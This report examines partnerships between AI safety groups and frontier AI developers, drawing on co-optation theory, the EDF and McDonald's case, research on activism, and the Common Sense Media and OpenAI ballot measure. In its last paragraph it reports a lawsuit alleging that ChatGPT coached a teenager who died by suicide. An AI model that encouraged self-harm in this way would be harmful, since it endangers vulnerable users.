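# When AI safety groups partner with frontier AI companies: who influences whom

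## Safety groups, AI companies and how to tell who is steering

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety groups are nonprofits, funders and campaigns that exist to reduce the harm AI might do, from fraud and cyberattacks to systems that escape human control. Many of them work closely with the companies they worry about.

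The groups do different jobs. Funders pay for much of the other groups' work. The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Research nonprofits study how to make AI systems behave as intended, or how governments might regulate them. Evaluators such as METR test models for dangerous abilities and review what companies write about their own risks. Campaigners organise protests and press for laws.

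A partnership is any lasting tie in which a group gives a company money, advice, staff, inspection or endorsement, or receives these from it. Open Philanthropy, for example, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Other groups have negotiated written safety promises, sent people to work inside the companies, or contributed research that the companies built into their products. Some funders of safety work provided founding capital. In each case the group hopes to influence the company, which also gains some means of influencing the group.

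### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley

Sociologists call the second kind of influence co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. Philip Selznick described the process in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The US Congress created the TVA in 1933 as a public corporation, which built dams, sold electricity and tried to develop a poor river basin. Its leaders promised to work through local people.

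Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares public responsibility for its decisions but keeps control of them. TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which helped distribute its experimental fertiliser but had little say over policy. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to people strong enough to hurt it, usually without announcing it. TVA left its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Under their influence, TVA retreated from its policy of keeping a wide belt of public land around its reservoirs and took the Farm Bureau's side against other federal agencies.

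In Selznick's book, the outsiders sometimes end up steering the organisation. Later writers have mostly kept the formal sense of co-optation, as this report does from here on. It means drawing critics into an organisation so that their opposition weakens while the organisation's course stays much the same. Selznick's other case still matters because a title or a formal role looks the same from outside whether or not it carries power.

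### Three outcomes and four questions

A partnership between a safety group and a frontier developer can produce three things: co-optation, constraint and capability acceleration. Constraint is a change in the company's conduct that requires it to give something up and that it would not have made without the group. Capability acceleration means making AI systems more powerful sooner than they would otherwise have been.

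A single partnership can constrain a company, accelerate its work and co-opt the safety group. For example, a group's researchers might help a company develop a training method that makes its models both better behaved and more useful. In return, the company agrees to delay the release of each new model by two months for testing. The group is pleased with the arrangement and depends on its access to the company, so it stops criticising the company in public. The delay is a constraint, the more useful model is an acceleration, and the silence may be co-optation. Whether the bargain was good depends on how large each effect is, which these labels don't measure.

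Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Did the company's conduct change? A new policy or committee counts only if people then act differently because of it.
2. Did the change cost the company anything, whether money, time, sales or a freedom it wanted to keep?
3. Would it have happened anyway? What would have happened without the partnership is the counterfactual, and nobody gets to observe it.
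4. Did the group's public positions or its independence change?

Showing that a safety group constrained a company requires evidence that the company changed course, gave something up by doing so, and would otherwise have carried on as before. The sign of co-optation is that the group has softened its position while the company has not changed. A group's silence alone is weak evidence, since it may have gone quiet because it got what it wanted. Whether a group accelerated capabilities depends on whether the same systems would have arrived just as soon without its money, people or ideas.

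### Why partners are not a fair sample

Comparing companies that have a partner with companies that have none is a misleading way to estimate what the partnered companies would have done alone, because companies and groups don't choose each other at random. Suppose five restaurant chains already plan to cut their packaging by a fifth and five others plan no cuts. If an environmental group works only with the first five, its partners will cut packaging by a fifth more than the others even if its advice has no effect.

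Groups do choose companies this way, and for good reasons. *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (Fastiggi, 1999) describes how the Alliance for Environmental Innovation, a joint project of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Pew Charitable Trusts, picked companies. Staff looked at a company's record on social issues, asked whether it tended to lead or follow, and looked for an insider to champion the project. They also looked for changes that would save money or raise sales. A company that passes such a screen was quite likely to improve somewhat without the partnership.

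Selection can also work in the opposite direction. The management scholar Kate Odziemkowska collected data on dealings between 500 large US companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe* reports that these included 357 partnerships and more than 1,800 clashes, and that many companies sought a partner only after activists had targeted them. Such companies may start out dirtier than their rivals, which would make partnerships look less effective than they are. However, the pressure on them might have led them to change even without a partner, so partnerships may also get credit for changes they didn't cause. Some companies under attack can't find a partner at all. Odziemkowska (2019), in *The Allies Of Others*, found that hostility toward a company across a movement can stop a group from cooperating with that company unless the group has ties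 to its peers through which it can negotiate their acceptance.

The same sorting probably happens in AI. A company whose founders already fear a catastrophe is more likely to invite inspectors in, and more likely to take precautions without being asked. There are also too few frontier developers to separate this sorting from the inspectors' influence statistically, so researchers mostly have to examine companies case by case.

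### The clamshell

EDF's 1990 partnership with McDonald's is a useful case to practise on because it is old, well documented and fairly simple. It has no real counterpart to capability acceleration. Environmental Defense Fund (2010) calls it the first partnership between an environmental group and a Fortune 500 company.

McDonald's then sold its burgers in polystyrene foam clamshells, and it was under considerable pressure over them before EDF got involved. Time's *One Big Mac Hold the Box* reported that Berkeley, Portland and Glen Cove, New York, had banned the material, about a dozen other cities had similar restrictions, and hundreds more towns were considering them. Schoolchildren picketed restaurants and mailed greasy boxes back to headquarters. Much of this was part of a grassroots campaign called McToxics. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in a 1989 column that the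 bans had done more than anything else to get industry's attention.

McDonald's had a reasonable answer. It had switched from paperboard to foam in the 1970s, after environmentalists complained about felled trees and a Stanford Research Institute study favoured plastic. Now it proposed to recycle the foam. Shelby Yastrow, its senior vice president for environmental affairs, told Time that the company could go back to paper but that "we see no reason to change".

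EDF made the first approach to McDonald's in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*. A joint task force began work in August 1990 with four members from McDonald's and three from EDF, as the company's director of environmental affairs recalled in a 1993 witness statement on the campaign site McSpotlight. EDF would take no money, McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion, and McDonald's did not promise to follow the advice, the Los Angeles Times reported in *McDonald’s to Do Away With Foam Packages*. By 1999, Fastiggi wrote, EDF's agreements also gave it the right to withdraw at any time, to publish a dissent in the final report, and to keep campaigning during and after the project.

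About three months in, McDonald's told EDF that it planned to extend foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF's staff argued against this by phone and in meetings. EDF's director, Fred Krupp, told the president of McDonald's USA that he would publicly refuse to endorse the plan, according to a University of Michigan teaching case from WDI Publishing. Yastrow told the Los Angeles Times that the most persuasive argument was that paper wraps would cut the volume of packaging by 90%, whereas 60% of the packages left the store and would not be recycled. EDF had also told the company how environmentalists would react to the decision. McDonald's announced the switch on November 1, 1990. By April 1991 its US restaurants had stopped using foam for sandwiches, the same environmental director testified in a London libel trial (transcript in McSpotlight's *Day 008*, 1994).

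#### What changed, and what it cost

McDonald's clearly changed more than its clamshell packaging. The task force drew up 42 initiatives, the list later grew to 80, and McDonald's had introduced more than 40 of them by 1993, according to the McSpotlight statement. In 1999 the Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's jointly announced that over a decade the chain had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than a million tons of cardboard and cut restaurant waste by 30%. The original goal was higher. *McDonald's Out to Cut Garbage* (1991), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, said the plan aimed to eliminate 80% or more of the garbage from the chain's US restaurants.

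The results are the partners' own figures. According to the 1991 report, the restaurants produced 2 million pounds of garbage a day before the changes, or about 7.3 billion pounds over ten years. The eliminated packaging weighed 300 million pounds, about 4% of that total, and the recycled cardboard weighed 2 billion pounds, about 27%. These percentages are rough because the chain grew during the decade, but they suggest that nearly all of the 30% came from shipping boxes that customers never saw. That fits with the estimate in Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* that almost 80% of the chain's waste arose behind the counter.

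The changes cost McDonald's little. Foam boxes were cheaper to make and kept burgers hotter, but an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fast-Food Chains Feel Pressure to Get Rid of Plastic* called the cost of switching to paper negligible. EDF says the whole waste plan added nothing to the company's costs. Kate Kellogg, reporting a talk by two members of the task force, put the saving at about $1 million over the collaboration, far less than the "billions" in the title of EDF's later page. McDonald's did abandon a recycling programme it had publicly defended, which must have been embarrassing, but the plan was still a weak constraint on the company at best.

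That is partly by design. Fastiggi argued that environmental initiatives usually last inside a company only when they bring it measurable business benefits, and EDF's partnership staff chose their proposals accordingly. A group that works on this principle will seldom ask for anything expensive. Its successes are real, but they are poor evidence that a group can get a company to do something that hurts its business.

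#### Would the foam have gone anyway?

McDonald's would probably have dropped foam boxes without the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), though it is hard to say when. Burger King had never used them for burgers, Carl's Jr. had dropped them in 1987, and Wendy's had tried them in 1986 and given them up. Within days of the announcement, Peter Montague wrote in an environmental newsletter that McDonald's had brought EDF in "only at the bitter end when the jig was up". EDF's head, Fred Krupp, claimed only that the task force "helped to persuade" the company. Brian Lipsett, an analyst for one of the groups behind the McToxics campaign, later quoted those words with some scorn.

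Montague's version is hard to reconcile with the last fortnight, when McDonald's was preparing to keep the foam and recycle it everywhere, then changed course after EDF objected. EDF seems to have had a large influence on the choice between foam and paper in the autumn of 1990. The case that it changed the outcome over a few years is weaker, because a national recycling programme might have failed and left paper as the fallback. According to the McSpotlight statement, few customers took part in the recycling trials and the sorting was poor.

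Krupp's threat to withhold endorsement also depended on the campaign, because it would frighten only a company that badly needed endorsement, and the pickets and bans had created that need. If the protests made McDonald's willing to change and EDF decided what the change would be, the credit cannot sensibly be divided between them. Evidence from foreign markets does not show how much each contributed either, because neither the US campaign nor the task force was aimed at those markets, and McDonald's switched to paper wraps in some countries while keeping foam in others.

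The strongest case that EDF changed what McDonald's did may be in behind-the-counter packaging, such as cardboard boxes, which children's protests did not target. But McDonald's says it had been reducing its packaging there since 1978, and a cost-conscious manager would presumably have pursued some of the later savings eventually.

#### Did EDF soften?

During the project, EDF behaved like an independent group, paying its own costs and opposing the plan McDonald's favoured. GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995) reports that EDF's newsletter afterwards called the switch to paper a "major victory" but paper itself only an "interim step". The McToxics campaign ended soon after the announcement because the company had met its central demand, which is not co-optation.

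Some signs point the other way. Hendrick reports in *Former McDonald’s Sustainability Chief* that Bob Langert, who ran sustainability at McDonald's for many years, told students that EDF's people had gone from "the enemy" to "my best friends". EDF had kept its name out of the company's promotion, but by 1999 it was issuing celebratory press releases alongside the company's chief executive. This warmth is co-optation only if EDF also dropped a fight it would otherwise have had.

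The rest of McDonald's foam packaging may have been such a fight. McDonald's kept using foam for hot drinks in the United States until a shareholder group, As You Sow, took up the matter in 2012, and for cups in markets such as Hong Kong for years after that. CHEJ (2018), the successor to a group that had led McToxics, credits As You Sow with the company's eventual promise to end foam packaging worldwide by the end of 2018. EDF may have had higher priorities, since the foam was a small part of the waste. It is hard to establish whether EDF would have led that fight if it had never worked with McDonald's, and about as hard to establish whether McDonald's would have given up the clamshell without EDF.

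## What a partnership does to protest

The pickets and foam bans gave McDonald's a reason to care what EDF thought of it. Many companies that look for a partner among their critics likewise want the protests to stop, or at least to move to a competitor, though they may also want the group's expertise. One executive told Mary-Hunter McDonnell, a management scholar at the Wharton School, that companies seek such partners so that "when the rocks get hurled, they'll be hurled at someone else". Odziemkowska repeats the remark in her dissertation and also quotes a World Wildlife Fund representative who said Procter & Gamble "needed WWF to ensure that they're not attacked by NGOs" over the wood pulp it bought.

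### What a company will pay for peace

Researchers call protests, boycotts, lawsuits and hostile campaigns against a company "contention." In a simple bargaining model, a campaign's expected cost is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A company that cares only about money will concede up to that amount to avoid the campaign.

In a hypothetical example, a company thinks there is a 40% chance of a campaign next year that would cost it $50 million in lost sales. The expected cost is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million, so the company would give up as much as that to remove the threat.

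Most deals reduce the threat of a campaign without eliminating it. Suppose a campaign would cost the company $50 million, and an agreement with one respected group cuts the chance of a campaign by anyone from 40% to 10%. The agreement saves the company an expected 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million, so it will concede at most that much. A group that arrives later with a different demand can get at most 0.1 × $50 million, or $5 million, even though it had no part in the agreement.

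The two maximums still add up to $20 million, so the movement loses nothing if the first group charges the full price. But that group may settle for $6 million, perhaps because it doesn't know how worried the company is, or because it values the relationship. The movement can then get at most $11 million, and the company keeps the other $9 million.

The model is crude because it assumes that the company knows the odds and wants only peace from a partner. A partner can also preserve some of the threat by reserving the right to leave, as EDF did, and a company that breaks a public agreement may suffer more than one that never signed anything. But the basic idea fits what companies do. Amer and Bonardi (2023), summarising earlier research, write that companies tend to address activists' issues when the risk to their reputation is high and have less reason to when it is low. Even then, many hold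 out. About 22% of the 210 boycotts in a study described by Kellogg Insight's *how do activists create change* ended with the company giving in.

### Protest from groups outside the deal

The later group in the example loses out only if a deal with one group makes campaigns by others less likely. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) tested this in *Ripple effects*, using records of conflict and cooperation between 136 environmental groups and 600 US companies. Because partners choose each other, they used differences in companies' and groups' willingness to work together that did not stem from the protests. Companies faced less contention after partnering with a group that was well connected in the movement or known for confrontation. Criticism from others, including the media, also fell.

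An earlier version of the study, in Odziemkowska's dissertation, gives some idea of the size of the effects. It covered 110 groups and 179 large companies from 2002 to 2012. The researchers and their assistants read about 34,700 news articles and press releases to find the events. Hostile actions against companies with partners fell modestly, from an average of 0.96 in the four years before a partnership to 0.81 in the four years after.

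Results differed a great deal between individual companies. Coca-Cola began working with Greenpeace on refrigeration after Greenpeace campaigned against its use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. Hostile actions by other environmental groups then fell from about four a year to one every two years. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, saw no fall after it joined the Nature Conservancy and Conservation International in a forest conservation project.

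Odziemkowska and McDonnell thought that personal connections might explain some of this, because a group that works with a company can tell its friends in other groups that the company is sincere, or ask them to leave it alone. They looked at groups that shared a board member with the company's partner. Overall, these groups were not significantly less hostile to the company, but they were when the partnership involved just one company and one group. If a connected group had acted against the company once in the previous year, the model predicted 0.2 fewer hostile actions in the next.

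This finding is weaker than it looks. The estimate implies that hostile actions fell almost to zero, but judging by the summary statistics, only about 135 of nearly 132,000 yearly pairings of a group with a company were of this kind. At the average rate of hostility, 135 pairings would produce about half a hostile action. Well-connected groups were more combative than average, so one or two hostile actions might be a better guess, but finding none would still not be very surprising.

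The evidence on combative partners is somewhat better. Odziemkowska and McDonnell reasoned that a partnership with Greenpeace would impress other activists more than one with EDF, because Greenpeace rarely cooperates with companies. Companies whose partner had taken at least one hostile action against anyone in the previous year faced 0.62 hostile actions on average, compared with 1.38 for companies with a more peaceful partner. After adjusting for the company's size, press coverage, environmental record and past protests, they found that each extra hostile action in the partner's record was associated with about 0.17 fewer against the company. They found no clear effect of the partner's respectability, which they measured by invitations to testify before Congress.

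McDonnell had found a larger effect in an earlier study of companies that joined activists' boycotts. Between 1993 and 2007, 43 large companies joined boycotts 74 times, and they faced 56% fewer activist challenges in the following year, Stanford Social Innovation Review reports. Many of them had already given in to activists on something else. If they tended to join after a year with unusually many challenges, the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

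### Satisfied or co-opted

Protest may also fall because the company has fixed the problem. In the dissertation, Odziemkowska and McDonnell called the fall in contention "indirect co-optation", but they did not measure how much the partnerships changed what companies did.

The researchers ran one test that bears on whether other groups hold back because they expect the company to clean up. If they do, protest should fall most after partnerships that aim to improve the company's own environmental performance, and less after outward-facing projects such as nature reserves or education programmes. With combative partners, the researchers found roughly the reverse, as the fall was statistically clear only for outward-facing projects. For groups that shared board members with the partner, the type of project made no difference.

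That is some evidence against the benign reading, but it isn't decisive. The groups in clean-up partnerships were less combative on average, so an effect of combativeness would have been harder to detect among them.

Better evidence would track protest and the company's conduct together. Suppose a paper company promises one group that it will stop buying timber from old forests. If it stops, and other groups drop their forest campaigns but keep campaigning about its river pollution, they have probably got what they wanted on forests. If it keeps buying the timber and all the campaigns fade, that looks like co-optation. Better evidence would also show whether protesters return when a company breaks its word.

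The protest may also move to another company. One NGO leader told McDonnell that his organisation sometimes approaches the second-worst company in an industry and offers it a choice between becoming the target and joining a campaign against the worst one. The company that joins faces less protest, but the movement is as aggressive as before. Odziemkowska and McDonnell counted hostile actions against each company, so their results can't show whether activists protested less overall or targeted other companies instead.

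A partnership might sometimes be worthwhile even if it does reduce pressure on companies. McDonnell (2021) points to research suggesting that companies activists haven't targeted are less likely to copy a reform won through confrontation. She thinks collaboration may be better at changing a whole industry, though it puts the group's reputation at risk.

### Radical flanks

In the bargaining model, it doesn't matter who creates the threat. A moderate group can win a concession from a company that mainly fears someone else, as EDF arguably did with the help of the McToxics campaign. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme groups affect how people treat its moderates. The effect is positive when companies, officials or donors turn to the moderates as the better alternative, and negative when the extreme groups discredit the whole movement.

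The sociologist Herbert Haines set out the idea in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He studied the outside funding of US civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. The moderate organisations' income rose, especially in the late 1960s, as Black Power groups became prominent and riots broke out in many cities. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors keener to support the moderates. The timing fits this explanation, but donors had other reasons to give in those years, and higher income doesn't show that the moderates achieved more.

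Experiments can separate these causes. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased this support by making the moderates look more reasonable, but radical aims did not. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about peaceful, violent and mixed protests, and found that the effects on public support depended on how far readers identified with the activists.

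However, violence can reduce support for the protesters who use it. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), the same three researchers had participants read about a clash between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, participants supported them less and supported the white nationalists more. All these experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a short text, not whether a company made a concession.

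Militants can also get in the way of a deal. When Pollution Probe, a Canadian environmental group, worked with a grocery chain to certify its products, Greenpeace attacked the arrangement, demonstrated at the shops and handed out satirical leaflets. *Frenemies* (Odziemkowska, 2022) studies this problem using 25 years of records, which Odziemkowska says took nearly four years to collect and code by hand from more than 160,000 documents (Reischauer, *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*). Attacks lead a company to look for a partner, but they also make a partnership more likely to anger the group's supporters and peers. Cooperative ties to hostile peers helped, as long as the group did not also compete with them.

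The dissertation version covers 118 groups and gives more detail. Activists don't pick their targets at random, so Odziemkowska used legal cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had brought against each company. Such cases attract activists' attention, and her method assumes that they lead to partnerships only by doing so. One could object that a company in trouble with the regulator might want environmental advice even without attention from activists, although she found that companies with partners fared no better in their EPA cases.

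On average, contention made a partnership less likely, but the effect depended on how divided the movement was. Odziemkowska measured division by how rarely a movement's radical and moderate groups cooperated. Among companies that had faced twelve hostile actions in the previous year, partnerships were about twice as likely with groups from the least divided movements as with groups from the most divided. In the most divided movements, contention did not make partnerships more likely.

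A split among environmental groups over trade fits this pattern. In 1993 six moderate groups, including EDF, backed the North American Free Trade Agreement, while more radical groups opposed it. The split lasted until the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. During the split, none of the companies that formed a partnership had been a target in the previous year, compared with nearly 40% afterwards. Odziemkowska warns that this evidence is only anecdotal, because companies and groups formed very few partnerships during the split.

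Odziemkowska also looked into whether moderates and radicals coordinate. The economist David Baron and colleagues had proposed that moderates have a reason to fund radicals' campaigns, since they benefit from the threat. She read the tax filings of groups that had worked with companies and found no such payments. Donors might well leave a group if they caught it making them. Moderates and radicals usually seem to have no arrangement, and they often dislike each other.

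### What an oil spill did to the oil industry's partners

A partnership also exposes a group to its partner's scandals. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and caused the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. *Bad Company* (McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes, 2021) used the disaster to study what happens to a group when its partner's industry is caught in a scandal. The groups had chosen their tactics before the spill, so the researchers could compare groups that had worked with oil and gas companies with groups that had fought them.

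According to *Bad Company*, a UC Davis summary, the study covered 500 groups. Contributions to groups that had worked with the oil industry fell by 61% on average, while contributions to groups that had fought it rose slightly. Partners of oil companies other than BP also lost contributions. Groups with oil partners may have differed from the others in ways that affected donations after 2010, such as in the kind of donors they attracted, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to such differences alone.

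The researchers also found that environmental groups in general became less willing to work with companies, including those outside the oil and gas industry. This finding is less certain because every group experienced the spill, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. That same summer, the US Senate gave up on a climate bill that some environmental groups and large companies had promoted together, and its failure may also have discouraged groups from working with companies.

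The donors' reaction gives a group reason to choose its partners carefully and to leave early if it expects trouble. But a group that stays has reason to defend the company, because a scandal would hurt them both. This may be part of why partners speak up for companies among their friends.

### Protest against AI companies

Some AI groups have no interest in a partnership. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent about two decades on technical research, now also campaigns for an international halt.

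In the bargaining model, meeting these groups' demands would hurt the company more than any campaign plausibly could. A developer won't give up its main business to avoid pickets. The groups therefore need governments to impose what they want, although their pressure may still help a more moderate group win a smaller concession. Groups with narrower demands can bargain directly with companies, as the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media did when it merged its California ballot measure with a rival one from OpenAI.

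Anthropic has had unusually close ties to the safety movement but has still attracted protest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI systems without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, was one of the speakers.

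This is some evidence against the idea that a company's allies in a movement protect it from the rest of the movement. However, a single protest can't show whether the idea is wrong, because nobody knows how many people would have come if Anthropic had never had such allies. Anthropic also had fewer of them by then, as Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the run-up to the share sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

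A hundred protesters also pose little commercial threat to a company that investors valued at about $1.76 trillion that evening. An AI developer probably has more to fear from researchers who refuse to work for it, or from politicians who take up the protesters' demands, than from a crowd outside its office. Friendly safety groups might help with either problem, since they can vouch for the company to researchers and politicians.

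The movement has argued for years about whether to cooperate. In a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI safety, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US organisation, argued that the movement had relied too heavily on insiders and should campaign among the public. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued against a pause, saying it would hold back safety research and could shift development to less careful countries. Anthropic argues that it should stay in the race because a careful company can succeed commercially and make its competitors compete on safety. Supporters of a halt tend to think that Anthropic's participation mostly adds another competitor.

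If AI safety resembles environmentalism, such quarrels will make it harder for groups to turn protest into agreements. A group that works with Anthropic now risks more criticism from its peers than it did when most of them trusted the company. Donors may matter less than they did after the oil spill, because a few large funders pay for much AI safety work, and their own plans and commitments would shape how they react to an AI disaster.

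Companies can also respond to critics with legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. OpenAI was then defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, over its plan to change its corporate structure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that while he and his wife were having dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

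Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that several groups had campaigned against the restructuring at about the same time. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin and Johnston denied taking money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

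OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't explain why it needed messages about a state bill. Whatever the company intended, a subpoena makes criticism more burdensome. In the bargaining model, this lowers the chance of a campaign even if the company concedes nothing. A subpoena can also backfire, and in this case it brought the small groups a good deal of sympathetic publicity.

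Nobody appears to have measured how partnerships affect protest against AI companies. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the environmental studies, but a researcher could record every protest, lawsuit and critical campaign against each developer, and the dates when partnerships began and ended. The researcher could then use shared board members, funders and former colleagues to identify which groups are close to a developer's partners. If those groups went quiet after a deal while more distant ones carried on, that would be some evidence of an effect. Looking at the developer's conduct over the same months would help show whether the groups simply had less to protest about.

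## A rival ballot measure becomes a joint one: Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media could bargain with OpenAI because it wanted things the company could accept. It is a nonprofit that rates media and technology for parents and teachers, and it wants AI companies to protect children, a narrower aim than most AI safety groups have. Within a year, it fought OpenAI over a California law, the two joined forces, and the legislature passed something different from what they had agreed on.

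Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* mentions an earlier partnership between Common Sense Media and OpenAI on AI guidelines and educational materials. In 2025, though, they were on opposite sides of Assembly Bill 1064, which Common Sense sponsored and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. It would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations and can act as a friend or partner. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, and parents could have sued, according to the legal briefing *Too much chatter* (2025).

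Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He signed a milder bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. In his veto message, as quoted by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Newsom said he wanted to build on SB 243 with another bill in 2026. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense blamed the technology companies for the veto and promised to bring back a stronger bill. So California was fairly likely to get a new chatbot law in 2026 whatever OpenAI did.

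### Two measures, one winner

Californians can also pass laws by popular vote, without the legislature or the governor. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that a week after the veto, Common Sense filed a ballot initiative that reused much of AB 1064's language. The initiative would also have sorted AI products by risk, required audits and banned phones in schools by July 2027. Families could have sued for $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or for three times their actual losses.

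OpenAI filed a competing initiative, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, on December 5, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The official papers list Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, as the proponent. CalMatters found that the measure largely repeated SB 243, which was already law. Each initiative had a clause that would void the other if both passed and it got more "yes" votes.

The clauses made OpenAI's initiative a serious threat to the Common Sense measure even though it proposed little. If 58% of voters had approved the Common Sense measure and 60% had approved OpenAI's, OpenAI's weaker rules would have become law even though most voters had backed the stronger ones. OpenAI could have blocked the stronger rules without persuading anyone that children need less protection, as long as its own measure sounded about as good and it had enough money to advertise it. CalMatters reports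 that critics called the move manipulative.

Common Sense also had leverage. Its founder, James Steyer, told KQED that the group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties. A contest between the two measures would also have been expensive. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California initiative about gig workers.

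On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they would back a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. "Rather than confuse voters with competing measures, we're working together," Steyer said in the announcement from Common Sense Media (2026). The group also described itself there as the measure's author.

### What the joint measure added

The joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), went well beyond SB 243, and so beyond OpenAI's December proposal. SB 243 and OpenAI's proposal were mainly about telling users that they were talking to a machine and responding to signs of suicide. The joint measure would have rewritten the chapter of state law that SB 243 created and added rules on several other matters.

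The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18. It would have barred their chatbots from encouraging children to withdraw from family and friends, simulating romance with them or claiming to be sentient. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children, and the sale or sharing of their data without a parent's consent. Companies would have had to assess the risks to children every year, pay for independent audits and alert parents to signs of self-harm.

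Common Sense gave up its ban on phones in schools, a small concession because a 2024 state law already required every school district to limit or prohibit students' phones by July 2026. OpenAI had no obvious stake in the ban.

It also dropped a ban on minors using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk, which was a bigger concession. The original initiative would have kept children away from certain products, while the joint one set rules for how products should behave when a child was using them. A company with one general-purpose chatbot would much prefer the second approach, because it could keep its teenage users by giving them a tamer version.

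OpenAI wanted credibility from the deal. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense had standing with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for "the societal license to be able to operate". At the time, several families were suing the company over suicides and delusions they blamed on ChatGPT.

### The right to sue

Common Sense Media's most valuable concession was families' right to sue companies, which its original initiative had included. The joint initiative left enforcement to the attorney general, a change Axios noted on the day of the announcement.

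The joint measure was also weaker on this point than the law it would have replaced. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual damages (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). In a February 4 letter to four legislative committee chairs, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), who represented eight technology and children's groups, described how the joint measure rewrote that section. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. The measure also appeared to bar class actions under any law over harm that AI caused to children.

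| Text | Who could enforce it | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | Attorney general and parents | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages in parents' suits |
| SB 243, signed October 2025 | Anyone injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
| Common Sense's initiative | Families, among others | $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or triple damages |
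| Joint measure, January 2026 | Attorney general only | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful |
| SB 1119, signed September 2026 | Public prosecutors, children and parents | In a mid-2026 draft, prosecutors could seek $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one |

If a chatbot harmed a child through 40 violations, the family could claim at least $40,000 under SB 243. It could claim $200,000 under Common Sense's first initiative and nothing under the joint measure, though the state could seek $40,000 from the company, or $400,000 if it proved that the violations were willful. Lawyers would argue over how to count violations, but the difference is large for a company with tens of millions of young users.

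The letter's complaint about individual suits was that families could not sue under the joint measure itself, so they could probably still have brought wrongful-death cases under other laws. In the best-known such case, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him.

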